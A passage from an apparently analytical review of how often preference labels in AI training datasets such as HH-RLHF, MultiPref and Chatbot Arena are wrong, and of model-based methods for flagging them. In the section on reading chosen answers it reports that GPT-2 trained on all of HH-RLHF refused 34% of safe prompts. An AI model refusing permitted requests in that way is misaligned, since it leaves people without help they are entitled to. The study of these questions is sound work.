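Ranking more models leaves smaller gaps between them. Jha calculates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, at least one would change position with 86% probability, and with twenty models this would be almost certain. Jha's main evidence for the method is that it gives 28% for six models, the same figure as repeatedly resampling the real data. The match is partly a coincidence, because the method assumes even spacing, and with the real, uneven gaps it gives roughly 60%. The exact probabilities are therefore unreliable, but crowded rankings are certainly more likely to change than sparse ones.

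A stable ranking is weak evidence that the individual labels are good. Jha suspects that the disagreement carries over to reward models, because they learn from one pair at a time, but the study tested only models used as judges.

### Model judges lean toward the crowd

Three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders. All three matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts'. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict in both orders, the first Qwen model matched the crowdworkers 53.8% of the time and the experts 46.9%. The rates were 47.9% and 42.7% for the second Qwen model, and 46.9% and 43.2% for Gemma.

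The effect is modest and somewhat fragile. In Jha's planned main analysis, which uses all the pairs, the crowd's lead shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the models it was no longer clearly different from zero. The models were also unreliable judges in general, as swapping the order of the answers reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs.

The most consistent model judge leaned least toward the experts. This counts against Jha's first suspicion, that noise was weakening the models' agreement with the experts, because noise should have affected that judge least. The models may instead have learned crowdworkers' tastes from crowdworkers' labels during training, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data they were trained on. Whatever the cause, a researcher who uses such a model to check crowdworkers' labels will probably find fewer errors than an expert would.

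### Checking Chatbot Arena votes

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked ordinary users' votes by having experts judge 160 randomly selected battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, did not know which model had written each answer and were told to check facts carefully with a search engine or other sources. Each label took three to five minutes.

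The experts agreed with the users on 73% to 83% of battles, and with each other on 79% to 90%. Two experts and one user vote per battle are enough for the three-rater formula, which estimates each rater's error rate without treating anyone as the answer key. For the battles against Llama-2-13B, users agreed with the experts 72.8% and 77.8% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, so the users' error rate e_c follows from:

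$$(1 - 2e_c)^2 = \frac{0.456 \times 0.556}{0.796} \approx 0.319 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_c \approx 22\%$$

The same calculation for the other raters and the other opponent gives:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Users with expert 1 | Users with expert 2 | Expert 1 with expert 2 | Users' error rate | Expert 1's error rate | Expert 2's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% | 21.8% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
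| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 13.4% | 17.5% | 4.8% |

In the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the first expert does worse than the users. A researcher would have reported that 26% of the votes were wrong after hiring only that expert, or 17% after hiring only the second.

With at most 160 battles per opponent, each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 5 to 7 points. If the users' agreement with both experts were five points higher or lower, their estimated error rate would be 16% or 27% instead of 22% against Llama-2-13B, and 7% or 20% instead of 13% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The difference between 22% and 13% could easily be chance.

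The formula also assumes that every battle has a right answer and that the raters' mistakes are independent. Battles that depend on taste raise the estimated error rates, and false statements that fool both users and experts lower them. The instruction to check facts makes shared mistakes less likely here than in most studies.

Ties are another problem, because the formula only works for two options and Chatbot Arena users can also vote for a tie or "both are bad". If Chiang and colleagues dropped the ties before calculating agreement, the error rates apply only to battles where both raters picked a winner. If they counted ties as a third verdict, some disagreements are between a tie and a narrow preference, and the formula overstates how often users picked the worse answer.

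Finally, the formula assumes that users err equally often whichever model gave the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo's win rates against Llama-2-13B cast some doubt on this. The two experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89% and 87% of battles. If users had erred at a uniform rate of 22%, its win rate among them would have been about 71%, but it was 81%. Either users made fewer mistakes than the formula implies, or many of their mistakes favored GPT-4-Turbo, but the sample is too small to tell.

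Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer. In one example, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about plant life cycles. GPT-4-Turbo gave just the correct option, and Llama-2-13B gave the correct option with an explanation. The researchers say the experts agreed less with users than with each other mostly because some users made mistakes or missed factual errors. This is plausible for the battles against Llama-2-13B, but in those against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed with the users more often than with the first expert.

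GPT-4 also judged these battles and agreed slightly more with the experts (76% to 81%) than with the users (just under 76%). The differences are small, but they don't show the lean toward the crowd that Jha found in newer models.

### Other checks on public votes

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar check of users' votes on answers to questions with images. Three PhD students, serving as the experts, labeled 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. Including ties, the figures fell to 56% and 59%. Under the same assumptions as before, the figures without ties imply error rates of about 20% for users and 13% for experts. With only 100 comparisons, the five-point gap in agreement could be due to chance. A ranking of the models based on a larger set of expert labels correlated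 closely with the ranking from users' votes (0.87). Model rankings held up similarly on MultiPref.

SciArena's voters are researchers who compare answers to questions about scientific literature. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 votes and judged 73.7% reasonable, 17.3% ambiguous and 9.0% incorrect. If the reviewers had been forced to pick a winner and had contradicted half of the ambiguous votes, the apparent error rate would have nearly doubled, to almost 18%. The reviewers had written the paper themselves, and asking whether a vote is reasonable encourages more leniency than labeling the pair from scratch.

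Surge AI, a data-labeling company, reported a much higher figure: it reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would produce about 50% disagreement. Surge AI does not say who reviewed the votes, how it selected them or how it handled ties, and it sells an alternative to volunteer voting. Its figure is therefore weak evidence about the typical vote, but its examples show that some voters reward plain errors. In one example, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

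The Chatbot Arena and VisionArena checks used models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than Llama-2-13B. Users and experts would probably agree less often on answers from today's leading models, because these models are closer in quality and their mistakes are harder to spot.

### When experts disagree with each other

Except in the battles against Llama-2-13B, experts in these checks agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the crowd, so a single expert's label is a poor standard for judging whether other labels are correct. The crowd can match the experts' accuracy while both make many mistakes, so these results do not show that crowdworkers are nearly always right.

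The gap could be small because the experts had limited expertise. Most were graduate students, and nothing in the Chatbot Arena or VisionArena checks suggests that the researchers matched them to each prompt's subject. But MultiPref's experts had relevant degrees and still disagreed with each other on half the pairs, so better matching alone is unlikely to eliminate the disagreement.

Many of the disagreements probably involve answers of similar quality. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref, treating pairs with more agreement among the four raters as stronger preferences. This raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 points compared with standard training. The gain suggests that raters split more often when two answers are close, which would not happen if carelessness caused all the splits.

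Even specialists can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health after an extensive session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The paper attributes the disagreement to systematic differences in the psychiatrists' clinical frameworks.

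Experts can be much more consistent on a narrower question. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies that experts had identified as dismissive of someone's feelings. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts split this way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowdworkers judged each conversation, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

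The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so it is hard to tell whether their disagreements reflect lasting differences in outlook or ordinary inconsistency. Having them rate the responses again, as Liu and colleagues propose for annotators, would help. An expert who reverses her own verdict a week later is adding noise, while two experts who each give the same verdict again but still contradict each other are probably applying different standards.

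## Relabeling Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by hand

Researchers have audited HH-RLHF more than any other preference dataset, mainly because so many of them use it. Chehbouni and colleagues counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. They surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Many of the others treated it as a benchmark for new training methods. Researchers who use it this way rely on its labels to compare methods, so wrong labels can distort the comparison as well as the models.

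Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, not produce an answer key, so they let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. But each pair was labeled only by the worker having the conversation, and when the researchers reviewed their workforce, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole dataset, each of them contributed about 6,500 comparisons on average, and one person's habit could affect thousands of labels.

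Switching tasks could also have caused errors. Workers on the harmlessness task picked the worse answer, but the researchers often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, where they picked the better one. A worker who lost track of which task she was doing would have recorded the opposite of what she thought.

### Reading the chosen answers

Chehbouni and colleagues checked the harmless part of the dataset. They first read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then sorted a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen conversations, or about 4,200. The readers were the paper's own authors, and one of them read each conversation. They accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful and looked only at how the model had responded:

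| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

A label compares two answers, and these categories describe only one of them, so it doesn't follow that 44% of the labels are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user who says he is a detective wants to frame someone for murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The chosen answer expresses some doubt, then asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could pick instead. The rejected answer proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The label is defensible even though both answers are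 terrible.

The unhelpful answers aren't evidence of wrong labels either, because workers on this task had to judge only harm, and a string of nonsense does less harm than a racist joke.

However, the paper's categories can't establish its explanation that workers chose the harmful answers only because the alternatives were worse. A chosen answer with tips for burglars counts as harmful whether the rejected answer gave better tips or politely refused, but if it refused, the label is wrong. The 43.7% therefore includes both wrong labels and correct labels on pairs where both answers were bad, in unknown proportions. The overall error rate could also be higher than 43.7%, because workers may also have chosen an acceptable or unhelpful answer over a better one.

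With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about ±1.5 percentage points, so the readers' judgment matters more. A second reading of 400 conversations gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, which, with these category shares, means the two readings agreed on about 70% of conversations. For example, one reader found a lukewarm answer about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, while another found it acceptable. But the totals were similar, with 162 harmful answers in one reading and 170 in the other. (The counts for one reading add up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one count is a misprint.) The overall shares are therefore more trustworthy than the verdict on any single conversation.

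A dataset could also do well under these categories. When the same researchers read the 58 examples in the harmless portion of a small Anthropic benchmark, they judged 62% acceptable and only 12% harmful.

Correct labels on such pairs can still teach a model bad habits. Chehbouni and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, on only the helpful part of the dataset and another on all of it. The word "sorry" appeared in 0.1% of the first version's outputs and 20% of the second's, often as part of a claim not to understand the question. The second version refused 61% of unsafe test prompts, but also 34% of safe ones.

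### Judging both answers

To find wrong labels, someone has to read both answers. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, did this for 160 pairs. They first had eight reward models score every pair in the dataset and counted how many preferred the chosen answer:

| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful part | Harmless part | Whole dataset |
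|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The paper's headline figure, that over 25% of the dataset shows low or no agreement, is the sum of the first two rows. It is the share of labels that were flagged, not an error rate. At least five of the eight reward models had been trained on HH-RLHF, including some of the labels they were used to check, which probably made them agree with those labels too often.

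Three annotators then judged 40 random pairs from each of the four groups, half from the helpful data and half from the harmless data. For each pair, they chose one of the answers, "both are good" or "both are bad", and explained their choice. As in the original project, they had no strict definition of a better answer. The majority verdict determined the result. If all three annotators disagreed, the pair counted as uncertain, as did less than 10% of pairs in each group.

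The annotators mostly sided with the reward models. The more reward models agreed with a label, the more often the annotators preferred the chosen answer and the less often they preferred the rejected one. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Fleiss's kappa ranged from "fair" (above 0.2) to "moderate" (above 0.4) across the various groups. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), a companion paper, gives 0.46 overall. Kappa was higher for the harmless part. Yeh and colleagues suspect that this is because the annotators readily agreed when both answers were bad, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the better answer was easier to identify.

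Nothing in the setup indicates that the annotators were experts or that the original labels were hidden from them. Two of the options were called "chosen is better" and "rejected is better". If the annotators knew which answer had originally been chosen, they may have deferred to that label, or looked harder for mistakes because the study was about unreliable data.

### What the mislabeled pairs look like

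Within the group where no reward model agreed with the label, Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs where a majority of annotators also disagreed with it. They attributed 64% of these pairs to plain mislabeling. The published percentages fit only one total, 33 pairs out of 40, with 21 of the 33 plainly mislabeled. With so few pairs, the 64% has a margin of error of about ±16 points.

In one pair from this group, which takes no expertise to judge, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected answer recommends a large dog bed, a pillow and toys.

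Another example is less clear-cut than the paper makes it look. A user who has been getting ideas for dates says that board games are a great one and asks for "any others". In the chosen answer, the assistant boasts of being an expert on board games and offers to invent one for the couple. In the rejected answer, it suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike or cooking together. The paper's main text changes the question to ask for other *activities*, which makes the chosen answer plainly wrong. In the original wording, the user could have meant other board games. The rejected answer is still better, since the chosen one names no games at all, but a worker who thought the user meant board games had some reason to prefer the chosen one.

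Yeh and colleagues sorted the unreliable labels by cause and found six. They did this separately for the overturned labels in the no-agreement group, for the pairs on which the majority chose "both are bad", and for pairs from groups where the annotators often disagreed:

| Source of unreliability | Overturned labels, no-agreement group | "Both are bad" | Low agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
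| Plain mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the first source is clearly a mistake by the original worker. The next three come from differences between people. When a user wants more things to do in San Diego, one rater prefers the answer with Legoland and another prefers the one with shopping and craft beer. When a user looks for software that reads e-books aloud, some raters value a follow-up question and others want a product name. When a user asks when Black Friday sales start, two raters can agree that both answers are correct but lack detail, yet one rates both good and the other rates both bad.

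The last two sources are bad pairs, such as two answers that both help a user plan a burglary. Even among labels that contradicted eight reward models and a human majority, about a third had a cause other than simple mislabeling.

The true share could be even higher. According to the companion paper, the researchers counted a pair as a mistake if the annotators had written no explanation, reasoning that such mistakes are usually obvious. That is probably right for pairs like the one about the dog, but an annotator may also leave a note blank because she is tired or can't say why she prefers an answer.

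### An error rate for the whole dataset

The annotators preferred the rejected answer in 25% of the sample, or 40 of 160 pairs, according to the companion paper. (It almost certainly describes the same pairs, because its breakdown of causes is identical.) A quarter of the sample came from the no-agreement group, which makes up only 7% of the dataset, so this rate needs the same weighting as any other sample of suspect labels:

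$$e = 0.071\,e_{0} + 0.187\,e_{1\text{–}3} + 0.372\,e_{4\text{–}7} + 0.371\,e_{8}$$

Here each e is the share of a group's pairs in which the rejected answer was better, and the subscripts give the number of reward models that agreed with the label. Yeh and colleagues show these shares only in a chart, so an exact rate with a proper margin of error would require their underlying counts. Their other figures still narrow it down. The no-agreement group must contain between 21 and 33 of the 40 reversals. The lower number counts only the plain mistakes, and the higher one assumes that the majority preferred the rejected answer in every overturned pair. The remaining 7 to 19 belong to the other three groups, with no more in each group than in the one before. The two most extreme ways to distribute them are:

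| Reward models that agree with the label | Share of dataset | Reversals out of 40, lowest case | Reversals out of 40, highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 33 | 21 |
| 1 to 3 | 18.66% | 7 | 7 |
| 4 to 7 | 37.16% | 0 | 6 |
| All 8 | 37.07% | 0 | 6 |
| **Weighted error rate** | | **9%** | **18%** |

So the annotators would probably have reversed between 9% and 18% of the labels in the dataset. The upper figure has a sampling error of about 6 points in either direction. The sample contains equal numbers of helpful and harmless pairs, but nearly three quarters of the pairs in the dataset are helpful ones. If the reversals were concentrated in the helpful pairs, the rate for the whole dataset could be as high as 26%.

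A narrower estimate, counting only plain mistakes, is more certain. Plain mistakes made up 21 of the 40 pairs from the no-agreement group. Weighted by the group's size, that is about 3.7% of the whole dataset, or roughly 6,000 training pairs, not counting any mistakes in the other three groups.

These estimates treat the annotators' majority as correct. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often people judging this dataset make mistakes. After an hour of training, 33 students in a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs, again half helpful and half harmless. Two students judged each pair and could choose neither answer. The study was about where disagreement comes from, so its agreement figures compare the students with each other and not with the original labels.

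The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and picked opposite answers on 19%, for a weighted kappa of 0.40. They had no clear preference in 20% of their verdicts. These figures imply that they agreed about 72% of the time when both picked a winner. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was wrong about 16% of the time. If Yeh and colleagues' annotators also made independent mistakes at that rate, a majority of three would still be wrong on about 7% of pairs. Some of the apparent reversals, especially in the two largest groups, could therefore be the annotators' mistakes.

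The students' preferences also depended on the format of the task. They rated the same answers one by one at another time, and the preference implied by a student's ratings matched her direct choice only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed. Many of these pairs evidently have no answer that a person will prefer regardless of how the question is asked.

This helps explain why Anthropic's own check looked so much worse. Its researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 37% of pairs, twice the upper estimate of 18%. If a fifth of the pairs have no clear winner, as the students' verdicts suggest, forcing a choice adds about 10 points of disagreement and raises the range to 19% to 28%. Much of the remaining gap could come from the sample, which Anthropic suspected was unrepresentative, and from the researchers' mistakes. Each of their verdicts came from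 one person rather than a majority of three.

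## Finding wrong labels with the help of models

Yeh and colleagues checked 160 pairs by hand, about a thousandth of HH-RLHF. This is only enough to place the dataset's error rate between 9% and 18%. A model can go through the whole dataset in hours and flag suspicious labels. Many published "noise rates" are just the share of labels that a method flagged.

### Reward models that contradict their own training data

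A reward model may score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, even in a pair it was trained on. Training mostly teaches it patterns that hold across thousands of pairs, and a single label that goes against those patterns has little effect on the scores.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used this to search HH-RLHF for mistakes. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different order each time, and averaged the ten score differences for each pair:

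$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,\text{chosen}) - r_m(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

An average well above zero supports the label. An average near zero means the models hardly distinguish the two answers, and an average below zero supports the opposite label. About 25% of the training pairs had an average below zero.

In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average difference is −5.86, which under the Bradley-Terry model means the chosen answer has about a 0.3% chance of being preferred. In another pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both answers just ask what kind. The average difference for that pair is 0.0027.

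To test the scores, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by average difference and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 lowest-scoring pairs, 54.4% of pairs with scores near zero and 95.6% of the 500 highest-scoring pairs. A strongly negative average is therefore good evidence of a wrong label, at least by GPT-4's standard, but an average just below zero, which the 25% figure also counts, is hardly any evidence.

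Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, went further and reversed every label that a single reward model contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, OpenAI's dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used the new labels as the ground truth in all their experiments. This is somewhat circular, because the technique they were testing also uses a reward model to find errors. It also assumes that the reward model is right about close calls. Xu and colleagues defend the reversals because a chat model trained on the new labels did better, but this would also be true if the reversals had merely fixed more labels than they broke.

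The bigger problem with both studies is that reward models learn any mistake that raters make consistently. If most raters pick the answer recommending honey for a baby's cough, the reward models will flag as wrong the few labels that favor the answer that warns about botulism. Using ten models doesn't help, since they all learned from the same labels and averaging them only removes differences that come from the training order.

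### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels in any kind of data. A classifier estimates the probability of each label for each item, without having trained on that item. Each label's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives it across the items that carry it. The method flags an item if a label other than the one it carries has a probability that reaches that other label's threshold.

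For example, suppose the classifier gives answers labeled "good" an average 80% chance of being good. The method would flag an answer labeled "bad" if the classifier gave it an 85% chance of being good. It would not flag one with a 70% chance, even though the classifier also rates that answer as more likely good than bad.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied Cleanlab, an open-source library for confident learning, to five public datasets:

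| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios. The ratio for HH-RLHF is about 27 times the ratio for PKU-SafeRLHF, but the items probably aren't comparable, so HH-RLHF's labels may not be 27 times as likely to be wrong.

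The 321,600 items for HH-RLHF are exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so the classifier apparently judged each answer separately as "chosen" or "rejected". But whether an answer was chosen depends on the answer it was compared with, which the classifier wasn't given, and a good answer may have been rejected because the other was even better.

This can produce many flags even if every label is right. Suppose answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, the better answer always wins, and the classifier knows each answer's quality q exactly. An answer of quality q then beats a random rival with probability q. Among chosen answers, this probability averages 2/3, which becomes the threshold for "chosen", and the threshold for "rejected" is also 2/3. The method flags rejected answers with a quality above 2/3 and chosen answers with a quality below 1/3:

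$$\int_{2/3}^{1}(1-q)\,dq + \int_{0}^{1/3} q\,dq = \frac{1}{18}+\frac{1}{18} \approx 11\%$$

A perfect classifier would flag 11% of the answers in a dataset with no wrong labels. If a classifier learned nothing useful, its probabilities would all be near 50%, as would both thresholds, and it would flag roughly half of all answers. The 47.77% for the Stanford data is close to this, so it may mostly mean that the classifier couldn't predict Reddit votes.

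The three low figures come from datasets that rate each answer, and ratings are easier for a classifier to predict. Pan and colleagues split these ratings at the median into high and low. For PKU-SafeRLHF they used the rating for severity of harm, so the 1.44% is probably not evidence about that dataset's preference labels. A low figure also doesn't rule out consistent mistakes. If GPT-4 overrated long answers throughout UltraFeedback, the classifier would learn to predict high ratings for long answers and probably wouldn't flag those ratings as errors.

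### Asking a model to choose again

The most direct method is to have a capable model judge each pair. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose between the two answers four times for each of the 76,256 training pairs in a version of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 picked the rejected answer at least three times on 27% of the pairs and split two to two on another 3%.

GPT-4 can make the same mistake all four times, so its four answers are not independent. The printed prompt also lists the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second. If the researchers never swapped the order, any bias GPT-4 had toward one position would have shifted the result, and asking four times would not have revealed it.

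The rate also varied a lot between the test sets for helpfulness. GPT-4 reversed 23% of labels for answers from Anthropic's early models, 30% for answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 42% for answers from models that had gone through RLHF. The crowdworkers may have made more mistakes as the answers improved. But better models also tend to produce pairs of answers that are harder to choose between, and GPT-4 would contradict more labels on those pairs even if the workers were just as careful.

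### Comparing a label with its neighbors

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for labels that clash with the labels of similar pairs, and only then ask a model for a verdict. The search has four steps:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, finds the 15 most similar prompts in the dataset.
2. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the pair with its answers in random order. The researchers record the probability it gives to the answer that the human rater chose.
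3. The model reads the pair again after seeing one of the neighbors, with its human label, as an example. The researchers repeat this for all 15 neighbors and record how much each one changes the log-probability of the original label.
4. They average the 15 changes and compare the result with the same average for the neighbors, in standard deviations.

For a pair i and its neighbor j, with label y and text x, the change in step 3 is:

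$$\Delta_{i,j} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Song and colleagues flag labels at both extremes, about 5% of the dataset in total. At the low end, a label has a normal probability on its own but becomes much less probable once the model is given similar pairs with their human labels. The average log-probability there drops from about −1.8 to −3.27. At the high end, the label is very improbable from the start (−3.67), and the examples raise its probability only part of the way to normal.

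Gemini 3.1 Pro then receives each flagged pair with the neighbor that most lowered its label's probability, and checks whether either label is objectively wrong. It is instructed not to count toss-ups or pairs where both answers are poor as wrong.

In one flagged pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home and insists he is fine. The chosen answer suggests he try driving to see whether it is safe. The rejected answer advises against driving if he feels drunk and offers to call him an Uber. In the neighboring pair, a user asks for help cheating out of a drunk-driving charge, and the rater chose the refusal. Gemini called the flagged pair's label wrong. A person could have spotted this without the neighboring pair, but would first have had to look at the flagged pair among thousands.

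### What the neighbor method found

Song and colleagues also had Gemini judge control groups that the method had not selected. These were randomly chosen labels for HH-RLHF and randomly chosen candidates from the unflagged pool for HelpSteer2, where the procedure was different.

| Data | Confirmed among flagged | Confirmed among controls |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| HH-RLHF, training split | 32.4% | 14.9% |
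| HelpSteer2, top-rated answers | 25.7% | 5.7% |

On the test split, the method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Gemini found the flagged label itself wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs, or about 141. Some of the 191 errors were in the neighbors, so dividing 191 by 450 would overstate the method's accuracy.

Flagging saves work but misses most errors. On the training split, Gemini found about one error for every three flagged labels it checked, compared with about one for every seven random labels. If 14.9% of the 160,800 training labels are wrong, the split contains about 24,000 errors, and only 2,750 of them, or 11%, were among the flagged labels.

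Song and colleagues got slightly better results with a simpler signal. They trained a model directly on the preference pairs and ranked the labels by how badly the model fit them partway through training. A wrong label ranked above a right one 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the neighbor method and 50% for chance. But the neighbor method can be used before any training.

Because all of these error counts depend on Gemini's judgment, Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the test pairs. Any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. At those rates, the models would agree fairly often by chance, and Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.2. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three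 confirmed just 38.

The models disagree partly because some are stricter than others about calling a label objectively wrong. The flagged pairs may also be harder than average. Still, the count is imprecise, since it falls from 191 to 38 as more models are required to agree.

The instructions could also have affected the count. Gemini's input included the human rater's choice, so it didn't judge the answers blind. Its prompt also put harmlessness before helpfulness, a rule that Anthropic's workers on the helpfulness task were never given, so some of the labels counted as errors may only break that rule. Gemini could also have missed errors that an expert would catch, since model judges in Jha's study agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

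### Top-rated answers in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 has ratings instead of choices, so Song and colleagues changed the procedure. They started with 8,433 answers that had the top rating for helpfulness, 4 out of 4. A good answer should be a useful example for similar prompts, so the method flagged 344 answers that, when used as examples, made the other top-rated answers much less probable. The researchers then searched for answers rated below 2 that were similar to the flagged ones and responded to similar prompts. This left 70 pairs of one high-rated and one low-rated answer.

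Gemini classified 18 of the 70 pairs (25.7%) as real contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 control pairs (5.7%). The samples are small, with exact 95% confidence intervals of roughly 16% to 38% and 2% to 14%, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Many of the confirmed cases involve facts that a rater could easily miss. One user wanted studies on road-reporting systems for a student project. The answer listed plausible titles that Song and colleagues could not verify, and it received a 4. A similar answer with equally unverifiable statistics received a 1. Other top-rated answers contained wrong calendar dates or ignored the requested format.

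The 25.7% applies only to flagged answers with a similar, low-rated counterpart, so it is not an error rate for top ratings in general. In some of these contradictions, the low rating could be the wrong one. The prompt also asked Gemini whether the first annotator had "lazily" missed a flaw, which encourages it to find one. Gemini got the same prompt for the control pairs, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either percentage.

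### CriticGPT and the "flawless" answers

A flag normally comes with no explanation of why a label is suspect. OpenAI tried to supply one in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) by training CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these ratings.

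The researchers then ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

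The 24% and 6% figures don't show that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had named a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT named a problem in 25% of all answers, people would have confirmed problems in 0.24 × 25% = 6% of all answers, no more than the second raters found alone. If it named one in 80% of answers, that share would be 19%.

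A strength of this design is that a person confirms each problem. With a critique, a rater can catch a false statement that two unaided raters would both have believed. But the critique can also mislead the rater. CriticGPT invented problems more often than human reviewers did, and the contractors read its critique before they decided. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases into the labels.

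Each of these labels applies to a single answer, so the 24% can't be converted into an error rate for preference pairs. An overlooked flaw in one answer reverses a preference only if the other answer is better overall.

### Why a flagged label is not yet an error

Contractors confirmed a substantial problem in only 24% of the cases where CriticGPT flagged one. Gemini also rated most of the labels that Song and colleagues flagged as acceptable. When most labels are right, we should expect many false alarms from an imperfect predictor.

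Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model picks the better answer with probability a, whether or not the label is right. If the method flags every label that the model contradicts, the flagged share is:

$$ae + (1-a)(1-e)$$

Only the first term consists of wrong labels. The second consists of right labels that the model got wrong. With 15% of labels wrong, the results are:

| Model picks the better answer | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong |
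|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 43% | 21% |
| 70% | 36% | 29% |
| 80% | 29% | 41% |
| 90% | 22% | 61% |

A weaker model flags more labels, and a smaller share of those are wrong. If every label in a dataset were correct, a model that is right 70% of the time would still flag 30% of them.

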